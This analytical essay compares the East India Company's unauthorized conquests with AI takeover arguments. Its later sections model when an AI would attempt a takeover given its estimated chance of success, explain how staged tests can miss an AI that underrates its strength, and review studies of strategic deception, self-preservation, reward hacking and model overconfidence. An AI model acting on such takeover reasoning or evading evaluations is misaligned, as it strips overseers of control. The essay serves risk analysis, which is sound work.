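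Smith thought that if Britain had never borrowed, and so had no interest to pay, its peacetime taxes of more than £10 million a year would have been enough for the most vigorous war. But Parliament had introduced many of those taxes to pay the interest. Without the debt, Britain would probably have had lower taxes and a smaller navy.

Britain could borrow more easily than France but still lost the American War, in which France fought on the winning side. Over the whole series of wars, though, credit looks decisive, because it let Britain recover from a defeat and pay for the next war. The French crown could not raise enough tax to service its own growing debt, and its search for an assembly with the authority to approve new taxes led to the Revolution of 1789.

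## The East India Company and conquests nobody at home ordered

In 1765 the East India Company, a private London firm with a monopoly of British trade with Asia, acquired the right to tax Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Few people in the Company had wanted territory in India. Bowen, in *The Business of Empire*, quotes a pamphleteer who told the Company's directors and stockholders in the late 1760s that they had reached this position "as if by dream". Some of their employees in India had pursued it much more deliberately.

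### How a trading company came to rule Bengal

For most of the half-century before 1756 the Company kept only small coastal settlements in India, at Bombay, Calcutta and Madras. It bought Indian textiles and Chinese tea and paid for them largely in silver. Each year the stockholders elected twenty-four directors, who managed the Company from an office in Leadenhall Street.

From the 1730s the Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of India, was losing control of its provinces, and rival claimants fought over them. Shovlin's *‘No more victories! No more conquests!’* explains that the British and French trading companies stood to gain if the claimant they backed won and to lose if he didn't, so they were soon fighting each other. Joseph Dupleix, the French governor at Pondicherry, told his superiors that the profits of trade could not cover the cost. He offered Indian allies troops in exchange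 for territory he could tax.

His superiors in France did not want it. In 1752 the royal commissioner of the French company wrote to him, "No more victories! No more conquests!", and asked for more merchandise and a better dividend. Alexander Hume, a former director who negotiated for the British side, also thought territory was worth little. Both companies' shares had fallen, and both governments feared that fighting in India would start a war in Europe.

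Talks began in June 1753 and lasted nearly two years. The French proposed that the companies stop acquiring territory, subjects and tax revenue, stay neutral in Asia if their countries went to war, and support each other against pressure from Indian rulers. Neither side trusted the other, and each wanted to keep what it had won. Then the French directors removed Dupleix, and his successor signed a provisional treaty with the British governor at Madras. Before anyone ratified it in Europe, French and British forces clashed in North America, and the Seven Years' War followed.

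These statements are good evidence of what the companies' leaders believed, because they predate the conquest of Bengal and so can't be excuses for it. Hume was bargaining and may have exaggerated his lack of interest, but the French commissioner was instructing his own governor. Shovlin suggests that a lasting agreement might have given each company a commercial sphere and left Indian rulers in charge. Such an agreement would also have needed more obedient governors than Dupleix.

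The war in Bengal started in 1756, when Siraj-ud-daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, attacked the Company and captured Calcutta. Robert Clive brought troops from Madras, retook the city and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June 1757. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) puts the Company's force at 3,000 and the nawab's at 50,000. The Indian historian K. M. Panikkar, whom Roy quotes, called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Most of the nawab's army never fought, because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed with Clive to change sides and become nawab himself.

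The Company won again at Buxar in 1764. The next year the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The income, estimated at between £2 million and £4 million a year, paid for a larger army. The emperor and the nawab remained the rulers in name. This suited the Company because the British Crown was claiming the new territories, and the Company could answer that the revenues were its private property, granted by the emperor and not simply won by conquest.

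### Pay, credit and continuity

Roy doubts that European military knowledge explains the Company's later victories. Indian rulers hired European officers and made cast-iron cannon under European supervision, while the Company's own soldiers were mostly Indians under a small number of European officers. The Company probably didn't bring more men to the decisive battles either, but far more of its men were regular soldiers, whom it could train and keep.

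The Company could keep its soldiers because it could pay them. When Haidar Ali, who ruled Mysore in southern India, ran short of money during one campaign, he paid his cavalry for fewer days and expected them to make up the difference by plunder. The infantry of the Marathas, a confederacy that dominated western and central India, rarely got the pay that regulations promised. By the early nineteenth century the Company was also granting pensions. In Madras a soldier could retire on half pay after 22 years, and the Bengal army gave land to invalided and retired soldiers. Roy found no record of a pension scheme in any Indian army. By 1808 the Company had a standing army of about 153,000.

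The Company raised about 90% of its war finance in India, even though borrowing there cost roughly twice as much as in England. British public credit, which was so important in the wars against France, therefore contributed little directly to the Company's wars in India. In an interview reported by Counterview (2019), the historian William Dalrymple counts the support of Indian financiers, such as Jagat Seth, among the main reasons for the Company's success. But Roy notes that all the major powers borrowed in the same Indian money market. He thinks bankers supported whichever government looked stable, so their support was more a result of the Company's strength than its cause. In the 1760s, debt payments took about a third of the net income of the Peshwa, the head of the Maratha confederacy. The Company's debt payments took nearly 20% of its revenue in the 1810s and later fell to 12%. These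 figures are half a century apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests why a banker might have preferred the Company.

The Company also benefited from rich land. Bengal yielded about £52 in revenue per square mile in 1795, while the Peshwa's lands yielded about £33 in 1800. But the nawabs had held the same land and lost it. Roy attributes the Company's greater success partly to how each government dealt with the people who collected its taxes. Indian rulers often paid their commanders by granting them the revenue of a district, so a long war could leave a ruler with less income for the next one. The Company came from outside and had no such commanders to satisfy. In Bengal it made landlords' property rights easier to sell, and it auctioned the estates of those who failed to pay their taxes. Its revenue in India rose from about £3 million in 1764 to £13 million in 1818, while the Peshwa's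 fell from £4 million to £1.6 million over roughly the same period. Some of the Company's gain came from taking its rivals' land, which it could by then afford to do.

The Company also outlived the people who ran it. A governor could die or go home in disgrace without starting a war over who would inherit his army. His successor took over the Company's debts and its promises to soldiers, which gave lenders and recruits a reason to trust the Company. In contrast, quarrels over the succession weakened the Maratha government at Poona. Ranjit Singh built a strong state in Punjab, but his death in 1839 revived the rivalry between its clans, and the Company annexed Punjab ten years later.

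This explains little about Plassey, which Clive won mainly by conspiracy. It better explains how the Company held Bengal and used its revenue to fight elsewhere. Even then the effect was slow. The Company suffered defeats in the 1770s, and only in the 1790s did it start winning the battles that settled who would rule India.

### What the directors and the Indian rulers saw

Some observers noticed the Company's military strength early. In 1751, six years before Plassey, the economist Malachy Postlethwayt wrote that it had become "a kind of military company instead of a trading one". Dupleix had already worked out that taxes could pay for troops and troops could win more taxes. The Dutch traveller J. S. Stavorinus saw the army too, but misjudged what it meant. He thought that if the English ever lost their power in Bengal, the probable cause would be the heavy cost of their military establishment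 at Calcutta. British writers were making a similar mistake about the national debt.

The directors also saw conquest mainly as an expense. In 1767 the Company's secretary, Robert James, told the House of Commons, "We don't want conquest and power". By then the Company had both, and he had reason to sound modest, so his words are weaker evidence than the letters of the early 1750s. But the directors were right that an empire would be bad for business. The government had to rescue the Company from bankruptcy in 1773 and again in 1783, and in 1793 the minister Henry Dundas said, "They prospered while they were merchants, and they have never prospered since". The directors could not stop their employees from acquiring an empire, and as the army grew, the Company's power depended less on its profits from trade.

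Roy finds that immediate fears about Indian powers did more to enlarge the Company's army than any long-term strategy did. But once the Company had committed itself to paying regular troops, it had to plan for the long term.

Indian rulers could see the army too, yet they never united against it, and several fought on its side. Historians have usually blamed short-sightedness, but Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, conclude that the Company's allies acted strategically. They studied the negotiations before the Third Mysore War of 1790–92, in which the Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad joined the Company against Haidar Ali's son, Tipu Sultan. In 1784 the British Parliament had passed Pitt's India Act, which limited the Company's freedom to attack Indian states without provocation. The Act made the Company's promises more believable and the Company a safer ally, which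 helped it defeat Tipu, one of its strongest opponents.

The Company fought the Marathas in 1803–4 and finally defeated them in 1818. That does not prove that the Marathas chose badly when they allied with it in 1790, when Tipu was a real danger to them and nobody knew how the next thirty years would go. Each alliance can be sensible when a ruler makes it, and a series of them can still leave one power with no rivals. Oak and Swamy's evidence, which comes from only one war, counts against the idea that Indian rulers failed to think ahead, but it doesn't show how far ahead anybody saw.

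### Seeley's "fit of absence of mind"

The best-known description of this history is by the Cambridge historian J. R. Seeley, who wrote in *The Expansion of England* (1883) that the English seemed to have conquered and settled half the world "in a fit of absence of mind". He was complaining about indifference at home, though people often quote the line as a claim that Britain got its empire by accident. He went on to say that the English had not let the empire change how they thought, and that when asked the size of the English population, they did not think to count Canada and Australia.

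Seeley was an unlikely authority on conquest. Parry (2024), in *Critics of Empire*, points out that he never visited the empire and seems to have thought very little about it until the late 1870s. He was much more interested in the settler colonies than in India, which he suspected added more to Britain's dangers than to its power.

When Seeley did discuss the conquest of India, he gave the people who carried it out clear motives. He thought the Company took the first steps to defend its trading posts. In the corrupt period that followed, he wrote, "we were hurried on by mere rapacity". After 1798, Lord Wellesley, the new governor-general, even made it a doctrine to intervene in Indian states and annex territory.

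This largely concedes the usual objection to his famous phrase, that Clive and others on the spot knew very well what they wanted. Clive wanted money and power, and got a great deal of both. In January 1759, six years before the grant of the diwani, he wrote to William Pitt the Elder suggesting that the British government itself take over Bengal, because so large a territory might be too much for a trading company. Dupleix had explained his own plan even earlier. These men acted with intent and had a fair idea of their strength.

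So the phrase roughly describes the public, but not the officers. It fits the directors less well than the public, since they had considered conquest and decided against it, but the people they had hired disagreed and controlled the army.

Moving to India could change a person's view. Seeley noted that Lord Hastings, who completed the defeat of the Marathas, had opposed Wellesley's policy before becoming governor-general but then adopted it.

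### Sind, 1843

The political scientist Nicholas Anderson calls this kind of conquest *inadvertent expansion*. His book *Inadvertent Expansion* opens with Sind, now a province of Pakistan. In late 1842 Sir Charles Napier, a major general serving the Company, decided without authorization to seize it. He considered its rulers tyrannical and a threat to the empire, but wrote in his journal, "We have no right to seize Scinde; yet we shall do so", and predicted that the seizure would be a useful and humane "piece of rascality".

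Napier marched on Hyderabad, a city in Sind, in January 1843 with 3,000 men. In February he defeated an army nearly four times as large at Miani. He had 63 men killed and 193 wounded, and the other side had as many as 6,000 casualties. He exiled the local rulers and declared Sind British. Sind was about the size of New York State and had nearly two million inhabitants.

The directors passed a resolution condemning Napier and demanding that Britain give the territory back. The prime minister, Robert Peel, privately called the affair disgraceful. But Britain kept Sind. William Gladstone, who was in the cabinet, later explained that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it".

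Anderson divides inadvertent expansion into two steps, and Sind fits both. First, agents on the frontier take territory without their leaders' authorization. Then the leaders find out and decide whether to keep it. "Inadvertent" describes only the leaders in the capital, since Napier acted deliberately.

### Why agents act, and why leaders keep the gain

The first step is what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, here the government or the directors, gives an agent the authority to act, and the agent does something the principal would not have done. This problem arises only when the agent knows things the principal doesn't and the two want different things.

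Because of distance, agents abroad knew more about local events than their governments did. In 1852, when a British commodore started a war in Burma on his own initiative, a message to London and its reply took about four months. No telegraph line connected Britain with India until 1870, and even after that the government had to rely on reports written by officers on the frontier. Officers could also ignore orders, and the French general Thomas Robert Bugeaud recommended burning instructions to avoid the temptation to read them.

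Aims differed partly because ministers in London and officers on the frontier faced different problems. A minister had to consider the whole empire, the other great powers and Parliament, so one border among dozens rarely seemed urgent, while an officer on that border saw it as the main danger he faced. Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general, took the frontier officers' view when he defended the conquest of Sind to Queen Victoria. He wrote that Britain had destroyed any balance of power in India and had to stay supreme to survive, so it often needed measures "wholly unsuited" to Europe. Agents also had private motives, such as glory and promotion, and they could usually expect their country to support them if something went wrong.

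Governments had few good ways to prevent conquests they had not ordered. They had so many remote posts to fill that they could not be selective about whom they sent, and they could not watch people thousands of miles away. Punishing a disobedient officer was difficult if he had won, because the public tended to treat him as a hero.

Anderson gives three reasons why leaders keep territory they would never have ordered anyone to take. The cost of conquest has already been paid, politicians and the public demand that the government support its own people, and withdrawal looks humiliating. An invented example shows that the first reason can be enough on its own. Suppose a territory is worth 50 to London, and costs 40 to conquer and 30 to govern over a ruler's lifetime. London would not order the conquest, because it would lose 20. But once an officer has taken the territory, the 40 has already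 been spent, and keeping the territory is worth 50 − 30 = 20. A government that sincerely opposed a conquest can therefore still be rational to keep the territory.

Some agents used these pressures deliberately. When Cecil Rhodes set out in 1890 to take what became Rhodesia, he recruited young men from influential families so that the British government would find it harder to abandon them.

Anderson weighs these pressures against geopolitical risk, the danger of economic isolation, war with a strong regional state, or a crisis with another great power. In the example, a risk that London values at 30 would turn the gain of 20 into a loss of 10, and London would give the territory back. In Sind, no other power had much at stake. In Tonkin, now northern Vietnam, French agents twice made conquests without authorization. Paris gave up the first in 1874 because it worried about how Germany and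 Britain would react. It kept the second in 1883, when it expected little trouble, but France was soon at war with China.

### How common unauthorized conquest was

To find out how often this happened, Anderson collected 258 cases from 1816 to 2014 in which a great power took foreign territory by force or coercion and meant to keep it. Bengal was conquered too early to be included. He counted a case as unauthorized if a primary source, or at least two secondary ones, indicated that no leader in the capital had ordered or approved it in advance. Of the 251 cases he could classify, 55 (22%) were unauthorized.

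Britain had 20 of the 55 cases and France had 19. Russia had seven, Germany and Japan had four each, and the United States had one, Andrew Jackson's invasion of Florida in 1818. Six of the British cases were in India and Burma, including the final defeat of the Marathas and both stages of the annexation of Punjab.

Anderson then compared the cases by whether the territory had a telegraph station when the great power took it and whether taking it carried high geopolitical risk. He counted the risk as high if, for example, the territory belonged to another great power or its ally, bordered a great power, or belonged to a strong regional state.

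| Condition | Unauthorized share where it was absent | Unauthorized share where it was present | Difference | Difference after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 38% | 8% | 30 points | 23 points |
| High geopolitical risk | 32% | 9% | 23 points | 14 points |

The last column comes from a regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability that a conquest was unauthorized when the others stay the same. Telegraph lines spread gradually and reached nearby places first, so a telegraph station might only indicate a later date or a shorter distance. Anderson therefore controlled for the year and the distance from the capital. He also controlled for whether the expansion was part of a wider war, whether it was an annexation or an armed conquest, how well the state could gather information about its own people and territory, whether it was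 a democracy, and how powerful it was. The telegraph and risk both remained statistically significant.

The telegraph result is more robust than the risk result. It held up in every alternative test he reports, including separate controls for each great power and each region. The risk result was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 unauthorized cases occurred, so it may partly reflect something particular to the European division of Africa.

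A more serious limitation is that the data contain only successful expansion. If an officer seized a town and his government quietly made him give it back, the episode often left little trace, and Anderson could not collect such cases systematically. The 22% is therefore the share of lasting conquests that nobody in the capital had authorized, not the share of unauthorized conquests that governments kept, which might be much higher or lower. The risk figures are also harder to interpret, because unauthorized conquests may be rare in risky places either because leaders gave them back, as Anderson's theory predicts, or because officers avoided those places. His paired case studies, such as the two in Tonkin, address this by including conquests that governments rejected, but there are only five of those.

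The 22% could also be too low. Leaders who had lost control of their own officers had reason to hide it, and historians often attribute a conquest to "Britain" or "Russia" without asking who ordered it.

Faster communication did not end the practice. Ten of the 55 cases happened where there was a telegraph station. The last was Manchuria, which Japan's Kwantung Army invaded in September 1931 without authorization from Tokyo. The government could contact its officers quickly but had too little authority over the army to stop them. The invasion brought down one prime minister, and an assassin killed the next. By March 1932 Japan had decided to keep Manchuria.

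## What AI takeover arguments assume about intent and awareness

Most well-known arguments about AI takeover concern a system that wants control, if only as a means to something else, and can judge when an attempt would succeed. Such a system has both intent and awareness. The East India Company's directors had neither when their officers took over Bengal, which raises the question of how far each argument depends on these two conditions.

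### Arguments about AI systems that seek power

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarizes the two theses on which Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* rests. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no interest in ruling people, but it kills them because they might switch it off and their bodies contain material it could use.

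The paperclip AI seeks control only as a means to make paperclips. It also has to work out that an attempt to take control would succeed, which is easy to take for granted in a system that plans far better than any human. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage covers actors who have one but don't use it, so an AI could have the advantage without knowing, though it would have to know to carry out the paperclip plan.

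The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument into steps in a 2022 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists six claims about the period up to 2070: (1) building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) *aligned* agents, which have the goals people intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

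*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that Carlsmith's argument applies to AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to reach a goal. Strategic awareness is Carlsmith's term for the ability to accurately model the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans and the environment. This ability gives an AI much, but not all, of the awareness a takeover needs. An AI might understand exactly what it would gain from controlling the world's data centres and still badly misjudge its chance of seizing them.

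In 2024 Carlsmith set out what an AI would need to attempt a takeover rationally. He counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. He also assumes that the AI's estimate of its chances is at least roughly right, though he notes that this assumption can be relaxed. The AI must care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to help bring them about, and its search for plans must be wide enough to include takeover. An AI that never considers such plans is unaware in the economists' sense, meaning that it has no estimate of its chances rather than a low one.

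Whether the AI then acts depends on its incentives. Carlsmith considers how well it would do by behaving, how much better a successful takeover would be, how averse it is to the steps involved, such as lying or killing, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. He argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily and by many routes. If so, the other factors hardly matter. A tiny gain is enough to justify an attempt that is nearly certain to succeed, and an AI that refuses to lie can find a route that doesn't require lying. If takeover is difficult, the details of what the AI wants matter much more.

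Carlsmith's point is about how powerful the AI actually is, but the AI's choice depends on how powerful it thinks it is. An AI that could easily take over but doubts that it could will weigh the risks as carefully as a weak one.

He also accepts that an AI might begin by seeking only a little more freedom or a few more resources, but he expects that at some point a takeover would involve AIs aiming at it directly. The East India Company fits that sequence fairly well, since it had held Bengal for more than thirty years before Lord Wellesley made annexation a doctrine.

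### Arguments that need neither intent nor awareness

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture the *decisive* hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. "Decisive" describes the event here, so it means something different than in "decisive strategic advantage". In her alternative, the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening institutions and economies until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include false information, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, all of which AI can cause without wanting anything.

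Kasirzadeh's distinction concerns how a catastrophe unfolds, not whether anyone intends it. An AI could gather power slowly while knowing exactly what it was doing, and a system unaware of its own strength could cause an abrupt disaster. A slow process therefore does not show that intent was absent, just as the slow growth of British India does not show that Clive had no ambitions.

Another route is passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their competitors are doing the same. The decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Arguments about gradual disempowerment, and a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also don't depend on a plan to seize power.

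| Argument | Must an AI want control? | Must it know that it can get control? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes, as a means to its final goal | Not to hold the advantage, but yes to use it |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Yes | Partly, since it must understand what power would bring |
| Carlsmith, 2024 | Yes, by the time it attempts a takeover | Yes, its estimate must be roughly right |
| Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis | Usually, though the definition requires only an abrupt event | Usually |
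| Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis | No | No |
| Passive loss of control | No | No |

### The evidence for power-seeking AI

Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of the experimental evidence for loss of control. They chose 19 studies of eight properties that are important for an AI to escape human control, according to published threat models. Three of the researchers separately rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in real use. Some studies dealt with several properties, so there were 25 assessments in total.

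"Plausible" in their verdicts describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. A study rated "insufficient" on any of the three questions counted as speculative, whatever it found. The last column of the table shows how much the verdict would change if the raters were stricter or more lenient.

| Property | What it means | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Strict to lenient scoring |
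|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and pursuing goals autonomously | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Learning a goal that fits training but fails elsewhere | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
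| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the reward used for training | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
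| Strategic deception | Inducing false beliefs to get some result | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

One review summarizes the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The main weakness was realism, since no study earned the top rating for whether its results would carry over to real use. According to the review, its selection also probably favoured striking positive results, because studies were chosen partly for their influence.

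The studies cover models available up to mid-2025, so the verdicts are already old and predate the 2026 incidents in which AI models attacked real systems during tests. The verdict on situational awareness is the least reliable, because it is the only one that reverses when the raters are more lenient.

None of the eight properties is an accurate estimate of a model's chance of winning. Situational awareness comes closest, because it includes a model's knowledge of its own properties. But a model could know that it is a language model and that somebody is testing it without knowing whether it could defeat the people responsible for it.

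Uuk and colleagues studied only active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, and within that only systems that seek power. They chose this focus because they thought a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. They list the omission of passive and delegated routes among the study's limitations and state that loss of control without power-seeking remains possible.

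Uuk and colleagues study one route to loss of control and don't claim it is the only one, but their result can mislead others who use it. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers of general-purpose AI have to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control. A developer who tested a model for these eight properties and found none of them would learn very little about whether its customers were handing over decisions they could no longer check.

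### An AI that underrates its chances

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and the status quo at 60. If it thinks its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p* to it, so it will try only if *p* is more than 0.6.

Now suppose the AI's true chance of success is 0.8, but it believes the chance is 0.4. An attempt looks worth 40, so the AI leaves things as they are. If it later learns the true figure, an attempt looks worth 80 and the AI goes ahead, even though its goals haven't changed.

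Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at *W*, a failed attempt at *F* and the status quo at *S*. It tries when *p*, its estimate of its chance of success, exceeds (*S* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*). A worse failure or a better status quo raises this threshold. For example, if *W* is 100 and *S* is 60, lowering *F* from 0 to −100 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. An AI that knows its true chance is 0.8 is then indifferent between trying and not trying.

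This creates a problem for tests of a model's tendencies. Another AI might value the status quo more than the AI above does, at 90.

| Value of the status quo | Chance needed before it tries | Behaviour if it believes 0.4 | Behaviour if it believes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | More than 0.6 | Does nothing | Attempts a takeover |
| 90 | More than 0.9 | Does nothing | Does nothing |

A developer who tests both systems while each puts its chance of success at 0.4 will see the same good behaviour from both. Neither system is hiding anything, and the results are accurate for that moment, but only one will still behave well after it learns how strong it is. A staged test would tell them apart only if both systems found it convincing and put their chance of success between 0.6 and 0.9. If success looked almost certain, both would attempt a takeover.

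If the developer also believes the chance is 0.4, the AI has an advantage that neither side recognizes. As in the earlier bargaining example, danger arises when only the stronger side discovers it.

An AI that believes its chance of a successful takeover is 80% when it is really 40% will try, and has a 60% chance of failing. A failed attempt warns people of the danger, which doesn't happen when an AI underrates its chances and never tries.

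### How well language models know their own abilities

So far, language models mostly overestimate what they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, although most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

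In another experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, with tasks chosen so that the model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed, so accepting made sense only if its chance of success was above 50%. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious, and they got little better at picking the right contracts.

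All the models chose more or less rationally given the chances of success they stated. Their mistakes came from overestimating those chances, whereas the AI in the takeover example underestimated its own. Barkan and colleagues conclude that overconfidence currently limits some of the risks from misaligned AI, but warn that models' estimates could improve quickly.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in newer models. AI agents attempted 100 difficult software tasks, then other agents running on the same model reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

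| Model | Average estimate after review | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on a different set of tasks and found that all of them were overconfident before starting. On one benchmark, the gap between predicted and actual success ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

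Models sometimes underestimate their chances of success. Of the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected for successful attempts, 11% put the probability of success below 30%. When they asked about work in progress, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its true success rate. The drop was nearly useless for predicting the outcome, because it was about the same size whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail.

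Models err more consistently about their own speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models overestimated how long their tasks would take by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. Speed would be one of an AI's main advantages in any contest with people, and a model that plans as if it worked at a human pace underestimates that advantage.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own particular abilities. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared cases where one model said yes and another said no. The more confident model was barely more likely to do better, and this edge disappeared when they controlled for overall performance. A Claude model's self-assessment was as likely to describe the performance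 of Google's Gemini as its own.

These models seem to have a fair idea of what language models in general can do. That helps an average model judge its own ability at an ordinary task, but a model that had just acquired an ability no earlier model had might well underrate itself by assuming it was like the others. A new and unusual ability is also the most likely source of an advantage that the model's developers have missed.

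Some evidence points the other way. An interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, found that recent leading models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and use it to make decisions. Models may also have more information about their chances of success than they express. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working, predict its success much more reliably than the text it writes. Moran and Whiting found that even a crude statistical analysis of the models' written reasoning beat their final yes-or-no answers on three of the six benchmarks. If models already have this information, further training might teach them to use it.

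All of these experiments used coding tasks, exam questions or similar exercises where nobody tried to stop the model, so they provide only indirect evidence of how well an AI would judge its chances against people who resist.

### Would a capable planner soon find out?

One reply is that ignorance of this kind can't last. An AI able to take over the world would need to understand it very well, and it would be odd if that understanding didn't extend to the AI itself. It could study published evaluations of its abilities, try small experiments, and pass on what it learned to other copies. The historical actors had none of these resources. Britain and its rivals fought over the Caribbean for two centuries without knowing that mosquitoes carried yellow fever, but we can infer little from that about how long a much better investigator would take to recognize its own advantage.

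Evidence from current models supports part of this reply. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *LADDER* that models could accurately report information they were given about their performance, but struggled to judge themselves reliably from experience. An AI could therefore learn its strength more easily from its developers' test results than from its own experience. Those results would not help if the developers had also missed the advantage.

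An AI would also find it harder to learn its chance of taking over than to learn whether it can write a program. The chance depends on how people would respond, and there are no successful attempts on record to learn from. A small trial could reveal the plan and prompt people to improve their defences.

An AI would not need to fully understand its advantage to use it. Toussaint Louverture planned a campaign around yellow fever without knowing what caused the disease. Similarly, an AI that noticed it kept succeeding at persuading people could rely on persuasion without knowing why it worked.

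A system that is better than humans at nearly everything would probably soon discover this. But developers test models before release, when a model may have had little chance to learn what it can do in the world. The faster it learns after release, the sooner those test results go out of date. Rapid learning therefore strengthens takeover arguments that require the system to be aware of its advantage, but it also makes good test results less reassuring to developers.

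### Thorstad's criticism of power-seeking arguments

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the assumption about intent by separating three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often conflate. The first is that power is useful for achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. The third is that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but many of the usual arguments support only the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

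Misalignment alone is not enough to make an AI dangerous. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly a threat. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed the harm. Thorstad finds no example of misalignment nearly that severe. In one experiment he discusses, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests, but it was a very simple system. He thinks models trained on most of human writing are much less likely to make such mistakes.

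As an illustration, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is weak evidence of what a model would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with how they behaved in nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking them to predict the behaviour of capable AI agents in general did just as well, at 0.28. More advanced models were no better at describing themselves. Models also predicted that they would behave less harmfully than AI agents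 in general. GPT-4o's reply shows that it could give the right answer, but Thorstad needs evidence of how a model would act.

Thorstad's logical point still holds despite this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) responds to an earlier version of his argument and accepts part of it. Tarsney defends the idea that power is useful to most agents. For example, suppose one option leads to outcome X, while another lets an agent choose later between Y and Z. If we know nothing about the agent's preferences, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a two-in-three chance that it prefers the option that leaves it the choice.

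Real options are often harder to compare. Tarsney proves that no measure of power useful to most agents can rank every pair of options, so we often can't predict what an AI will do from knowing that it finds power useful. We can predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would let it bring about almost any outcome it liked.

His model also assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities and uses them to choose the best option. If an AI had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power but thought the chance was almost zero, it would not behave as the model predicts, at least until it learned more.

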